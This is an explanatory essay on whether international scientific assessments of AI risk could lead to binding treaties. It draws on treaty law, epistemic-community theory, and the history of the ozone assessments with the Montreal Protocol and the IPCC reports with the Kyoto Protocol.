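# Do international scientific assessments of AI risk lead to binding rules?

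## What a scientific assessment is and how it might lead to a treaty

An international scientific assessment of AI risk is a formal review in which a group of experts judges, for governments, what existing research shows about the dangers of AI. Two efforts now produce these assessments: the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025. No global treaty on AI risk exists, but many people expect the assessments to help bring one about. They expect, roughly, that scientists will agree on the danger, governments will accept their conclusions, and those governments will then bind themselves to limits.

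That story is plausible, but it is hard to test as it stands, because "agreement" and "treaty" each cover several different things.

### What an assessment adds, and what experts can agree on

In a scientific assessment, a panel reviews a whole literature, judges which findings hold up and how firmly, and records where specialists still disagree. A single paper reports one team's result, and a minister who reads it cannot tell whether the next paper will overturn it. An open letter shows that its signatories hold a view strongly enough to sign, but they choose themselves, and the letter rarely sets out the evidence. Governments usually ask for an assessment, and often nominate authors or comment on drafts, which makes it harder for officials to dismiss the result as someone else's opinion.

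The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) wrote in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, that governments facing a technically obscure problem have plenty of raw data and guesses about what other states intend. They lack, and look for, an interpreted account of how some physical or social process works and what will probably follow from it, which is what assessments exist to supply.

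Convergence is growing agreement on the same findings. It can happen among individual experts, between successive reports from one body, or between separate bodies. Agreement between two bodies is stronger evidence the more independent they are. If both draw on the same authors and papers, the second report adds less than it seems to.

What the experts agree about also matters a great deal. Every member of a panel might accept that an AI system could help an attacker shut down a power grid, but disagree about how likely this is. One member may put the chance in the next decade at one in ten and another at one in a thousand. Even if they settle on one in a hundred, they can still disagree about whether to license the developers, make them pay for damage, or leave them alone and spend the money on a sturdier grid. That decision depends partly on costs and values, on which scientists have no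 special authority. A treaty needs governments, rather than scientists, to agree on a response, so most of the work of reaching one remains after a panel unanimously finds that a risk is real.

### The legal ladder

A binding commitment is an obligation that a state accepts under international law, usually by ratifying a treaty. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a 1999 glossary, a document's binding force depends on whether the parties meant to create legal rights and duties, and its title normally has no overriding legal effect.

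Declarations are usually the least binding kind of international instrument. States often choose the word to signal that they are stating aspirations and accepting no obligation, as they did in the Rio Declaration of 1992. But the 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which was not binding when it was adopted in 1948, later gained some binding force through custom, meaning long practice that states accept as law.

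A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and procedures and leaves specific limits to later agreements. A protocol is a later treaty under that convention, and it usually sets those limits. The United Nations gives the ozone agreements as its example. The Vienna Convention of 1985 came first, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 added specific obligations. This arrangement lets governments that agree a problem exists, but not on its size or remedy, commit to general duties now and negotiate limits later. A framework convention can therefore be binding and still require almost nothing that costs money.

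A treaty usually goes through several stages before it binds a state. Adoption fixes the wording but binds nobody. At an international conference, it normally takes a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting. If ratification is to follow, signing does not bind a state to the treaty's terms, but the state must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratifying the treaty is how a state consents to be bound, and the gap between signing and ratifying gives its government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. When it ratifies, a state may enter a reservation, which excludes or changes particular provisions for that state, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would undercut the treaty's purpose.

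Entry into force comes last. Most multilateral treaties require a set number of states to consent first, and some also require certain kinds of states to be among them. Once in force, the treaty binds only the states that consented.

A treaty can take years to enter into force. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies these rules, dates from 1969 but entered into force only in January 1980. A companion convention of 1986, which extends the rules to treaties with international organisations, had still not entered into force when the United Nations issued its guide in 1999.

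The forecast "there will be an AI treaty by 2035" is too vague to score. It could come true if countries adopt a framework convention, even if those with the largest AI companies never ratify it. A more useful forecast for someone who cares about limits on what those companies build is whether those particular countries will ratify a treaty with specific obligations, and its probability should be much lower.

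### Four possible links

Suppose an assessment appears and, some years later, a treaty enters into force. The sequence alone leaves at least four explanations open.

The assessment may have caused the treaty. In that case, ministers read the findings, concluded that limits would benefit their own countries, and negotiated them. Without the assessment, there would have been no treaty, or a later and weaker one.

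Something else may have caused both the assessment and the treaty. The obvious candidate is public alarm after an accident, which pushes governments to ask scientists for an assessment and to negotiate a treaty. If so, the treaty would have come about without the assessment.

Governments that already wanted a treaty may have commissioned the assessment. Haas notes that leaders sometimes seek expert advice to justify a policy they mean to pursue anyway. The experts then work out the details, warn of likely conflicts and help build support, and they can share the blame if the policy goes wrong. He adds that these experts may end up steering the policy towards goals the leaders never had in mind. An assessment commissioned to justify a treaty can therefore still affect the outcome.

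There may also be no link between assessments and treaties. States have negotiated hundreds of environmental agreements, and assessments are common too, so some agreements will follow an assessment by chance.

The difference between these explanations matters a great deal to someone who wants a treaty and is deciding whether to spend years working on an assessment. It matters less to a forecaster, who can treat the assessment as a signpost, an observable event that should raise or lower a forecast whether or not it causes the outcome. The assessment and the treaty may share a cause. Similarly, when shops in a river town sell out of sandbags, a flood is more likely, because heavy rain upstream leads to both. Or governments that are already willing to make a treaty may commission the assessment. Similarly, a couple who pay for a survey of a house are more likely to buy it than a couple who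 don't, because people mostly order surveys on houses they already want. In both cases the assessment is informative even though it doesn't cause the treaty.

If public alarm drives both the assessment and the treaty, the assessment helps a forecaster predict the treaty only to the extent that the forecaster cannot observe the alarm directly. Someone with good polling already has most of the information. The assessment also stops being a useful sign if something other than public alarm produced it. For example, if a foundation paid for a third AI assessment, that would not make the public more alarmed, and so would not make a treaty more likely by this route.

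If governments willing to agree a treaty commission an assessment, they reveal most of their intention by commissioning it, and the report published years later may add little. Reluctant governments also have reasons to order a study. Haas notes that decision makers can use expert information to defend a policy of waiting and watching, and to put off responsibility until someone else holds office. A forecaster should weigh a signpost by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the signpost is if the outcome is coming than if it is not. If governments that want a treaty and governments that want to avoid one are equally likely to request an assessment, the ratio is one, and the forecaster learns nothing from the request.

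History can help separate these explanations. The 1992 issue compared the beliefs and behaviour of policymakers in one country over time, and compared countries where expert groups were active with countries where they were not. If assessments cause treaties, governments should change position after the findings appear, and the change should be largest where the experts had the best access. If a government was already calling for a treaty before it asked for the science, the better explanation is that it commissioned the assessment because it wanted a treaty.

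### Experts inside governments

If assessments do sometimes cause treaties, there must be some route by which findings turn into policy. The best-known account is Haas's theory of epistemic communities. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain, and its members share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would help
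- standards for judging whether a claim in their field is valid
- a common policy project

Economists as a profession do not qualify as an epistemic community, but Keynesian economists might, since they share values and a programme as well as training. Interest groups do not qualify either, because Haas expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate if new evidence undermines their causal beliefs, whereas a lobby would stay in the debate.

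The process starts when officials face a problem they do not understand, often after a crisis has disrupted their routines. They may not even know where their own country's interest lies. They turn to specialists, who explain what causes the problem and who stands to win or lose. Sometimes the specialists cause the disruption themselves, when one of their findings reaches the news. The officials use this advice to decide what their state should want and to rule out options the specialists regard as hopeless. Officials in one country then influence those in another, and members of the specialists' network take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their view of the problem becomes the normal one. Cooperation can then outlast the balance of power that first made it possible.

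This route requires government posts for scientists to fill. Haas points to the growth of the administrative state. Around 1950, about 70 independent countries had 850 ministries between them, and by 1975, 140 countries had 2,500. Between 1972 and 1982, 118 countries set up agencies for the environment and natural resources. Government jobs for environmental scientists thus became available at about the time their subject was becoming a matter of diplomacy.

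The theory of epistemic communities attributes influence to experts who agree on a problem's causes and on what policy should follow. An assessment panel does not always fit that description, which matters for AI. A government that picks members to represent the full range of expert opinion will get people who disagree about causes and probably about policy. Those differences may make their agreement that a risk exists more convincing, but the panel may lack the shared views that the theory treats as the source of influence.

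Haas acknowledges that the theory has limits, the first of which is power. G. John Ikenberry's study in the issue, on the economists behind the Anglo-American settlement after the Second World War, suggested that expert agreement was possible only in areas away from political conflict. That makes the theory harder to apply to AI, which large states regard as a source of economic and military strength. Experts may also be divided, and when the evidence is ambiguous and they split into camps, governments tend to decide on political grounds. Earlier research on science and policy had mostly found that scientists' influence was slight and short-lived. Finally, the theory describes how experts gain influence, whether or not they are right, so a mistaken consensus could lead to a treaty in the same way.

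The evidence is also limited. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observed that the idea had developed little since 1992 and that most of the research consisted of single case studies focused narrowly on groups of scientists. A single case can show that experts shaped a particular agreement, but not how often experts who agreed with one another had no influence, which a forecaster needs to know.

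### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

A second group of scholars studied why some assessments have influence and others do not. Mitchell (2006), in *Global environmental assessments*, a comparative volume he edited with William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson, traced the difference to salience, credibility and legitimacy. *From regional climate models to usable information*, a 2024 paper on climate modelling, defines these terms. Information is salient if it is relevant to its users' decisions. It is credible if it meets the scientific community's standards of plausibility and technical adequacy. It is legitimate if its producers worked fairly and without bias, and considered the values and interests of the people it concerns. Information needs enough of all three to have influence. An excellent report will change nothing if it addresses a question that no minister faces, and a timely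 one will also fail if half the world regards it as a rich countries' project.

*Information as Influence* (Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, 2002), an earlier working paper by the same circle, probably contains the most useful refinement. It treats the three qualities as judgements that audiences make about an assessment, so the same report can be judged differently in different places. Scientists in London may find it credible while officials in Nairobi find it illegitimate because none of their own experts helped write it. This may not matter much for domestic policy, but a treaty needs the consent of many governments, so the report has to be accepted in every country whose consent is essential.

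Clark and colleagues also argue that these judgements are shaped by the institution's rules on who takes part, how the question is framed and what the assessment covers. These rules involve trade-offs, and probably no design does best on every criterion with every audience. Giving governments a say over the wording should make a report more legitimate in their eyes, but may make scientists suspect that diplomats bargained over the findings. Concentrating on the questions ministers are asking this year makes a report more salient, but can lead its authors to claim more than the evidence supports.

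This account explains failure too easily. After a negotiation collapses, one can nearly always find some audience that thought the science irrelevant or the process unfair. To test the account, researchers would have to record, before the outcome is known, which governments regard the assessment as relevant, sound and fair, and then check whether those governments ratify the treaty.

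## The ozone assessments and the 1987 Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is probably the best-known treaty to follow a scientific assessment. Governments signed it when scientists had only partly established the danger, although the usual account is that scientists agreed first. By 1986 most specialists accepted that these chemicals could destroy ozone, and that growing emissions would eventually destroy a lot of it. But at the time of signing, nobody had shown what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole, or that ozone was already declining elsewhere. That evidence arrived over the next six months, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals completely.

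| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argue that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most aerosol sprays |
| March 1985 | Governments sign the Vienna Convention, which sets no limits |
| May 1985 | Joe Farman and two British colleagues report the Antarctic ozone hole |
| 1986 | The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) publishes an international assessment led by US scientists |
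| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol |
| About two weeks later | Scientists announce the first results from research flights over Antarctica |
| March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel reports losses over the northern hemisphere |
| June 1990 | Governments meeting in London agree to phase out CFCs by 2000 |

### The chemistry and a decade of changing estimates

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. A small amount of it in the stratosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can damage DNA and cause skin cancer. Companies used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they are non-toxic and barely react with anything. Molina and Rowland saw that this stability threatened the ozone, because CFCs do not break down or wash out in rain before they drift up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light eventually splits them and frees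 chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide. When the chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair up and the chlorine is free to react with more ozone. A single chlorine atom can therefore destroy a great many ozone molecules. Some CFCs last for more than a century, so the damage continues long after emissions stop.

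American shoppers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half before their government acted, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's comparison of the ozone and climate treaties. In 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in non-essential sprays, and US aerosol production fell by nearly 95%. The United States had accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use, so this was a large cut, but it cost little because people can easily do without spray cans.

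The case for governments going further depended on how much ozone CFCs would destroy, and the estimates changed sharply. In 1976, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at 7.5%. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that the Academy raised its estimate to 16.5% three years later, with half the loss expected within 30 years. A British government report from about the same time judged that scientists understood too little for such numbers to mean much. The Academy then cut its estimate to between 5% and 9% in 1982 and to between 2% and 4% in 1984, according to a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology.

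The estimates changed because the models were incomplete and sensitive to the assumed growth of emissions. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), his study of the ozone case, Haas noted that at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 light-driven processes occur in the stratosphere, and that most models included about 150 or fewer of these. Projected harm to public health was 90% greater if emissions grew by 2.5% a year than if they grew by 1.2%.

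These revisions changed how many skin cancers ozone loss was projected to cause. The *Los Angeles Times* (1986) reported that the Academy's 1982 panel expected each 1% of lost ozone to cause another 12,000 to 30,000 cases. At that rate, the loss estimated in 1979 would cause roughly 200,000 to 500,000 extra cases, while the loss at the bottom of the 1984 range would cause as few as 24,000.

For a while, US policy followed the estimates. In 1980, after the high estimate, the EPA proposed extending its controls beyond aerosols. The effort stalled as the estimates fell and the Reagan administration took office. By 1982, some US delegates were saying they would not have banned aerosols in 1977 if they had known what they now knew.

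In 1983, the United States began to support international controls even though estimates of ozone loss were still falling. Sunstein points out that it was asking other countries to copy its aerosol ban, which would have protected Americans at little or no extra cost to them. The arrival of a new head of the EPA also seems to have contributed to the change. When governments signed the Vienna Convention, a framework agreement, two years later, the Academy's latest estimate was the lowest it had ever published. That timing is hard to explain if growing scientific alarm drove the diplomacy.

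International assessments also existed by then. A committee of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) had produced one in November 1979, and NOAA, the US agency for oceans and atmosphere, lists another from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) in 1981. The Montreal Protocol set binding limits only in 1987, eight years after the UNEP assessment.

### From Vienna to Montreal

The Vienna Convention obliged its members to exchange research, cooperate on standards and take domestic measures to protect people from ozone-depleting chemicals. The negotiators had failed to agree on limits, but at the last moment the United States and its allies introduced a separate resolution. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student essay, recounts that the resolution authorised UNEP to reopen negotiations and aim for a binding protocol in 1987. Governments therefore set the 1987 target two months before Farman's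 paper appeared and the year before the WMO published its assessment. Those two documents cannot explain why governments were negotiating a protocol, though they may explain how strict it was.

Farman's group had measured ozone from Halley Bay in Antarctica and found that levels in the early southern spring were about 40% lower than in the 1960s. No model had predicted such a drop. Richard Benedick told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that the group at first hesitated to publish because the result seemed too fantastic. Satellites had also been taking readings over Antarctica, but engineers had programmed the computers to discard values so far below what the models predicted.

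Chlorine over Antarctica roughly tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion without any visible effect on ozone, but once it passed about two parts per billion, ozone collapsed each spring. Scientists worked this out only later. In 1985 and 1986 they disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or some natural process was responsible.

NASA and NOAA had already launched the international assessment in 1984, together with the WMO, UNEP, the US aviation regulator, the West German research ministry and the Commission of the European Communities. About 150 scientists from various countries worked on it for more than a year. Their report, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, ran to three volumes and nearly 1,100 pages of text, and concluded that continued growth in CFCs would produce large losses of ozone.

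The assessments left much uncertain. Benedick, the chief US negotiator, cites the assessment in his account of how weak the direct evidence still was. Thirty years of measurements showed no statistically meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live. The models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions. The few measurements of ultraviolet radiation at ground level showed a decrease. Most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly because it did not fit the models used to argue for controls.

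Formal negotiations began in December 1986. The United States proposed to cut CFCs by 95%, with support from Canada, New Zealand, Finland and Norway. The European Community, led on this point by France, Italy and the United Kingdom, wanted only a freeze. Many developing countries saw the issue as someone else's problem. An Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." In September 1987, governments settled on a cut of 50%, a compromise between the American and European positions. The cut also had some scientific support, since the models of the time implied that it would leave only minimal ozone depletion.

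### The Protocol's terms

The treaty covered eight chemicals, five CFCs and three halons, which are related compounds containing bromine. Its text, in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), sets limits on consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it can destroy. The schedule, measured against 1986 levels, was:

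- for CFCs, a freeze from July 1989
- a cut to 80% from July 1993
- a cut to 50% from July 1998, unless a large majority of the parties voted to drop it
- for halons, a freeze from January 1992 and no cuts

Production could exceed the consumption schedule by 10%, and by 15% in the last stage, to supply developing countries or to let companies concentrate production in fewer plants. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay the whole schedule by ten years, as long as it stayed below that level.

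The treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not join. Within a year of its entry into force, members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members. From 1993, any CFCs a member exported to non-members counted toward its own consumption limit. Members also agreed to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and to ban imports of those from non-members. As more countries joined, non-members had a smaller market for their exports. A non-member could avoid the import bans only by showing that it was meeting the treaty's limits.

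The review clause did the most to connect the treaty to later science. Beginning in 1990, and at least every four years after that, the parties had to reassess the limits in light of scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, after expert panels had reported to them. They could then tighten the limits on any listed chemical, by consensus if possible. Failing that, a two-thirds majority was enough if it accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the listed chemicals. The decision would bind every party six months after official notice, including those that had voted against it, and no government had to ratify it. Adding new chemicals required a separate amendment procedure.

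Negotiators probably liked this clause because it let them put off arguments they could not settle. UNEP's 1987 draft still contained, in square brackets, rival proposals for certain compounds. One would have frozen the compounds at the first meeting after the scientific review expected in 1990, while the other would have left the decision on whether to freeze them until that meeting.

### The evidence that came after signature

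While diplomats were finishing the text in Montreal, an international expedition was flying instruments into the Antarctic stratosphere aboard a DC-8 and a converted U-2 spy plane. Its preliminary results came out about two weeks after the signing. The expedition had found chlorine monoxide, the molecule that forms when chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone, and the worst seasonal ozone loss yet recorded. These findings tied the ozone hole to chlorine, most of which came from industry.

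In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, which NASA had set up to re-examine past measurements, reported that ozone had also fallen over the northern hemisphere. The loss between 1969 and 1986 was 1.7% to 3%, and up to 6% in winter. According to Benedick, the most alarming implication was that the models behind the Protocol were probably underestimating future losses, since they had predicted neither the hole nor the losses elsewhere. Scientists now calculated that merely stabilising chlorine at its existing level would make the Antarctic loss permanent, so a treaty that halved emissions would not solve the problem.

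Sunstein lists the 1988 panel among the findings that helped lead to the negotiations for the 1987 treaty. The panel's findings came after the treaty, so they cannot have contributed to it. The mistake shows how easily later accounts of a well-known success can rearrange events so that the science comes first.

The panel did affect later decisions. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced within a week that it would stop making them altogether. The review of the treaty then began earlier than its text required. The Montreal Protocol Scientific Assessment Panel reported in 1989, and one chapter of its report drew on a study of possible substitutes that fifteen CFC manufacturers had sponsored. At London in June 1990, governments agreed to end production of CFCs by 2000 and set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. The case that assessments led to binding limits is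 thus much stronger for the later ones than for the earlier ones, but by then the treaty already existed and had a procedure for using them.

### What scientists agreed on in September 1987

Whether scientific consensus came before the treaty depends on whether one means consensus on the mechanism of ozone depletion, the loss of ozone, or the cause of the Antarctic hole.

By 1987, thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper, specialists broadly accepted that CFCs reach the stratosphere, release chlorine there and destroy ozone. Most also accepted that continued growth in emissions would do serious damage, and by 1986 DuPont's own scientists were among them. Specialists were much less sure how much damage it would do or how soon. The Academy's estimates had varied by a factor of at least four between 1979 and 1984.

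Countries agreed to the Montreal Protocol before researchers had established any decline in ozone outside Antarctica. Over Antarctica, satellite images had confirmed by August 1985 that ozone was collapsing each spring. Edward Parson (2003), in *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, a chapter of his history of the ozone treaties, describes two disturbing claims from 1985, one of extreme seasonal loss in Antarctica and the other of large losses worldwide. Investigators did not resolve these claims until the year after the Protocol.

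The cause of the Antarctic ozone hole was nearly settled, but still in dispute, when countries signed the Montreal Protocol. Many scientists suspected chlorine, but natural explanations remained possible until the results of the research flights came in.

Governments accepted binding limits based on an agreed mechanism and an uncertain forecast, before harm had been proved outside Antarctica. This is an encouraging precedent for anyone who wants governments to act early on other risks. But growing scientific agreement cannot be the whole explanation, because the same mechanism and forecasts of greater ozone loss were already available in 1979.

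### Why governments signed

Haas thinks a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials was decisive. He concluded from more than 35 interviews and from UNEP and State Department files that this epistemic community supplied governments and companies with information and affected both the timing and the strictness of the controls. He considers winning over the United States and DuPont its most important success, because that changed the situation for everyone else. Benedick, who led the US delegation and so was hardly a neutral observer, agrees that scientists were indispensable and that a deal required a common body of data. But he insists that the evidence was unproven when he negotiated, which complicates any simple account of the agreement as a scientific triumph.

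The 1986 assessment had the advantage of being more international than the Academy's reports, which American scientists had written for an American audience. The European Commission and the West German government both helped to sponsor it. Sunstein, drawing on Parson's history, writes that its conclusions were "generally taken as authoritative." The best evidence for this is that DuPont accepted the case against CFCs even though it was their main producer. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of the company's strategy, reports that two DuPont scientists ran their own analysis in June 1986, using models and assumptions similar to the WMO's. They found that continued growth in CFCs would significantly deplete the ozone layer under almost every scenario they tested. They recommended capping production, and senior managers agreed.

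But the European Community kept resisting cuts even though its own Commission had sponsored the assessment. Parson himself, in a passage Sunstein quotes, mainly credits activist US officials for the 50% figure, because they took an extreme position and held it for months against growing opposition at home and abroad. The figure did not come from the assessment, though the assessment may have made the officials' position respectable.

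As raised earlier, governments may commission assessments because they already want a treaty. This partly fits the ozone case. NASA and NOAA launched the assessment in 1984, the year after the United States began to support international controls. But at that point the United States wanted other countries to stop using CFCs in spray cans. By the time it began negotiating seriously in late 1986, it wanted to eliminate nearly all uses, including those its own industry depended on. The assessment and the discovery of the ozone hole are the main possible explanations for this change.

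Karen Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* (1994) emphasises how a small group of experts with no conventional political or economic power persuaded policymakers to think in generations rather than electoral terms. For a government that thinks this way, uncertainty is a reason to act early, since nobody can quickly remove chemicals that stay in the air for a century. The American Clean Air Act had used similar reasoning since 1977, when Congress allowed the EPA to regulate a substance if it "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the stratosphere and endanger health. The Protocol's preamble also refers to precautionary measures.

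The Antarctic ozone hole probably strengthened the case for precaution even though scientists could not yet explain it. Maxwell and Briscoe call it a political trigger if not a scientific one. People could picture a hole in a protective shield much more easily than a slowly declining average, and because no model had predicted the hole, there was reason to worry about what else the models had missed. Precaution does not explain why the British government drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. According to Benedick, Britain, for political reasons, even stopped funding the Antarctic mission that had discovered the hole, and the American chemical manufacturers' association paid for it instead.

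Sunstein's explanation is that controls were an extraordinarily good bargain for the United States. He reproduces the following EPA estimates, as reported by the economist Scott Barrett, of the Protocol's effects on the country in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | Costs | Benefits | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries follow the Protocol | 21 | 3,575 | 3,554 |
| The United States alone makes the same cuts | 21 | 1,373 | 1,352 |

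Nearly all the benefits of cutting CFCs come from health. The EPA projected that more than five million Americans would die from skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 with a 50% cut in CFCs. Even acting alone, the United States would gain about 65 times what it spent, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by leaving the cuts to others. It still had good reason to want a treaty, because acting alone would mostly delay the ozone loss. Unilateral American cuts would reduce the expected loss in 2050 from 15.7% to 10.4%, but other countries' emissions would raise it to 49% by 2100, compared with 50% without any controls and 1.2% with the Protocol.

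Sunstein calls the estimates contemporaneous but gives no date for them, so they are better evidence of how the bargain looked in Washington in the late 1980s than of what officials had read before they signed. In 1987 the White House budget office opposed strong controls and the EPA favoured them. A separate study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers certainly mattered that year. It found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than controls would cost, whether one used industry's cost estimates or the EPA's, and Benedick called this finding a "major break". The Senate had meanwhile voted 80 to 2 for aggressive action. Some opponents in the administration were ridiculed for suggesting that people could simply wear hats and sunglasses, and Reagan sided with the negotiators.

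Daniel Magraw, in a reply accompanying a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, objected that cost-benefit analysis is not a reliable method. That is a fair criticism of the numbers, particularly since they extend to 2165, but Sunstein's claim requires only that officials believed the treaty was a good bargain. A bigger difficulty for Sunstein is that the estimated benefits depended on the science, so the American national interest in 1987 was partly something atmospheric scientists had discovered. To value the treaty, economists had to multiply a forecast of ozone loss by an estimate of the cancers each percentage point would cause. If they had used the Academy's 1984 figures, the benefits would have been far smaller.

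Barrett puts more weight on enforcement and on the risk that production would move to countries outside the treaty. The trade rules reduced that risk, which mattered for American companies as well as for the atmosphere. DuPont wanted as many countries as possible to join the treaty so that rivals could not keep making cheap CFCs elsewhere.

DuPont's interests had changed by then. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, notes that the Protocol is often cited as one of the clearest examples of business influence on environmental negotiations, with chemical firms first opposing and later supporting a binding agreement. Maxwell and Briscoe explain this change, which they say produced a coalition of "the green and the greedy". The aerosol ban had left American producers with too many factories, and the real price of CFCs had barely risen in a decade. Substitutes would sell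 for five to ten times as much, and only a few large firms could make them. CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, so customers would accept the increase, but nobody would buy substitutes while the cheaper CFCs remained legal. Governments could create the market by restricting CFCs, and an international treaty would do so without giving DuPont's European competitors an advantage.

This is persuasive about why DuPont accepted controls, but it does not explain the timing well. CFCs had been a poor business since the late 1970s, and DuPont's chemists had identified possible substitutes by then. If higher profits were enough, the company should have lobbied for controls in 1980. Instead it helped to organise a trade association to fight them, then stopped funding research on alternatives. It changed course in 1986, after the discovery of the ozone hole and the WMO assessment, when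 it also expected Congress or the EPA to impose strict rules at home. Even then it supported only a limit on production and maintained that the science did not justify immediate cuts. It accepted the 50% reduction partly because it feared stricter rules from Washington.

Europe provides the opposite evidence. Its governments had the same assessment and knew about the same ozone hole, but Britain's largest producer, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), still had a profitable trade in CFCs and had not faced an equivalent of the American aerosol ban. The European Community resisted deep cuts until after the signing. By March 1989, according to press reports cited by Haas, its twelve members had agreed to ban the chemicals. In the meantime, scientists had established both the northern ozone losses and the cause of the hole, and ICI had come to expect profits from substitutes. These two changes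 came so close together that it is difficult to say which persuaded the governments.

Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary. One success cannot prove that, because all three were present. The differences between countries support the more limited conclusion that agreement on the mechanism helped to move a government and a company that could afford to act, while governments that expected their industries to lose insisted on more proof. Sunstein tries to separate the effect of the science from that of the costs by comparing the ozone treaty with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, where the expected costs to the United States were much higher.

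## The climate panel's reports and the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 is the only global treaty that has set legally binding limits on countries' overall greenhouse gas emissions. Governments adopted it two years after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) first concluded that people were probably changing the climate. The dates only partly support seeing Kyoto as a second case, after ozone, in which scientists agreed and governments then bound themselves, because governments decided to negotiate new targets before the IPCC reached that conclusion and settled on making them binding after it. The IPCC has since become far more certain, but apart from one extension of Kyoto, governments have not accepted binding targets for their total emissions again.

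### How the IPCC writes and approves a report

The WMO and UNEP, which had both sponsored the 1986 ozone assessment, created the IPCC in 1988. Its members are governments, but scientists write the reports. Every five to eight years, three working groups review the published literature on the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit it. The IPCC does no research of its own. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among them. The authors are unpaid. The 2021 physical science volume had 234 authors, who dealt with about 78,000 review comments.

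Experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments then comment on the short summary for policymakers. Under an older version of the IPCC's rules, expert review normally lasted eight weeks and never less than six. According to the IPCC (2024), each chapter also has two to four review editors, who take no active part in the drafting. They check that authors have considered the comments properly and that the text reflects genuine controversies.

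IPCC authors use two scales of defined terms to state how sure they are of a finding. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and reflects how much evidence supports the finding and how consistent that evidence is. On the probability scale used in current reports, "likely" means a chance of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "extremely likely" at least 95%. The IPCC adopted the probability scale for its 2001 report, so its earlier findings don't have these probabilities attached.

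Governments then meet to approve the summary line by line, by consensus. The authors attend and can object to wording that the chapters do not support. Governments accept the much longer chapters as a whole, which the IPCC (2024) defines as agreeing that they give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view. After acceptance, authors may make substantive changes to a chapter only to keep it consistent with the summary. The authors' power to object to the summary's wording limits how far diplomats could use this rule to rewrite the science.

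Governments help write the panel's reports. A minister who dislikes a finding therefore has to explain why the ministry's own delegate agreed to it, and a minister who wants to act can cite it without first defending the scientists. Clark and colleagues thought a government role might give an assessment this kind of legitimacy, at some risk to its credibility.

Governments are slow to approve the IPCC's reports. Their 2023 meeting to approve the report that closed the panel's sixth cycle ended 49 hours late, according to the IISD, a Canadian research institute whose reporters attend the sessions. The delay led to complaints that the meeting was not inclusive. Overruns are hardest on small delegations, which cannot easily keep someone in the room for two extra days. In late 2025, governments again failed to agree on when the next reports should appear, according to the IISD's reporting service,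 the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). Some wanted all three volumes ready for the 2028 Global Stocktake, the review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time to study the drafts.

The effect on content is harder to judge. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC*, a press account of the 2023 session, says major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, succeeded in weakening the summary. The IISD concluded that no single delegation dominated. Both could be true, since several countries can each weaken a different sentence. Governments also add material, and in recent cycles their review and approval have made the summaries 17% to 53% longer.

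### Each report and what followed it

| IPCC report | Human role in warming | What followed | Legal status of emissions targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Not yet distinguishable from natural variation | Framework Convention, 1992 | A non-binding aim for industrialised countries |
| 1995 | "Discernible" | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Binding on industrialised countries that ratify |
| 2001 | Likely the main cause | US rejection of Kyoto, 2001 | Binding on fewer countries |
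| 2007 | Very likely the main cause | Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Voluntary pledges |
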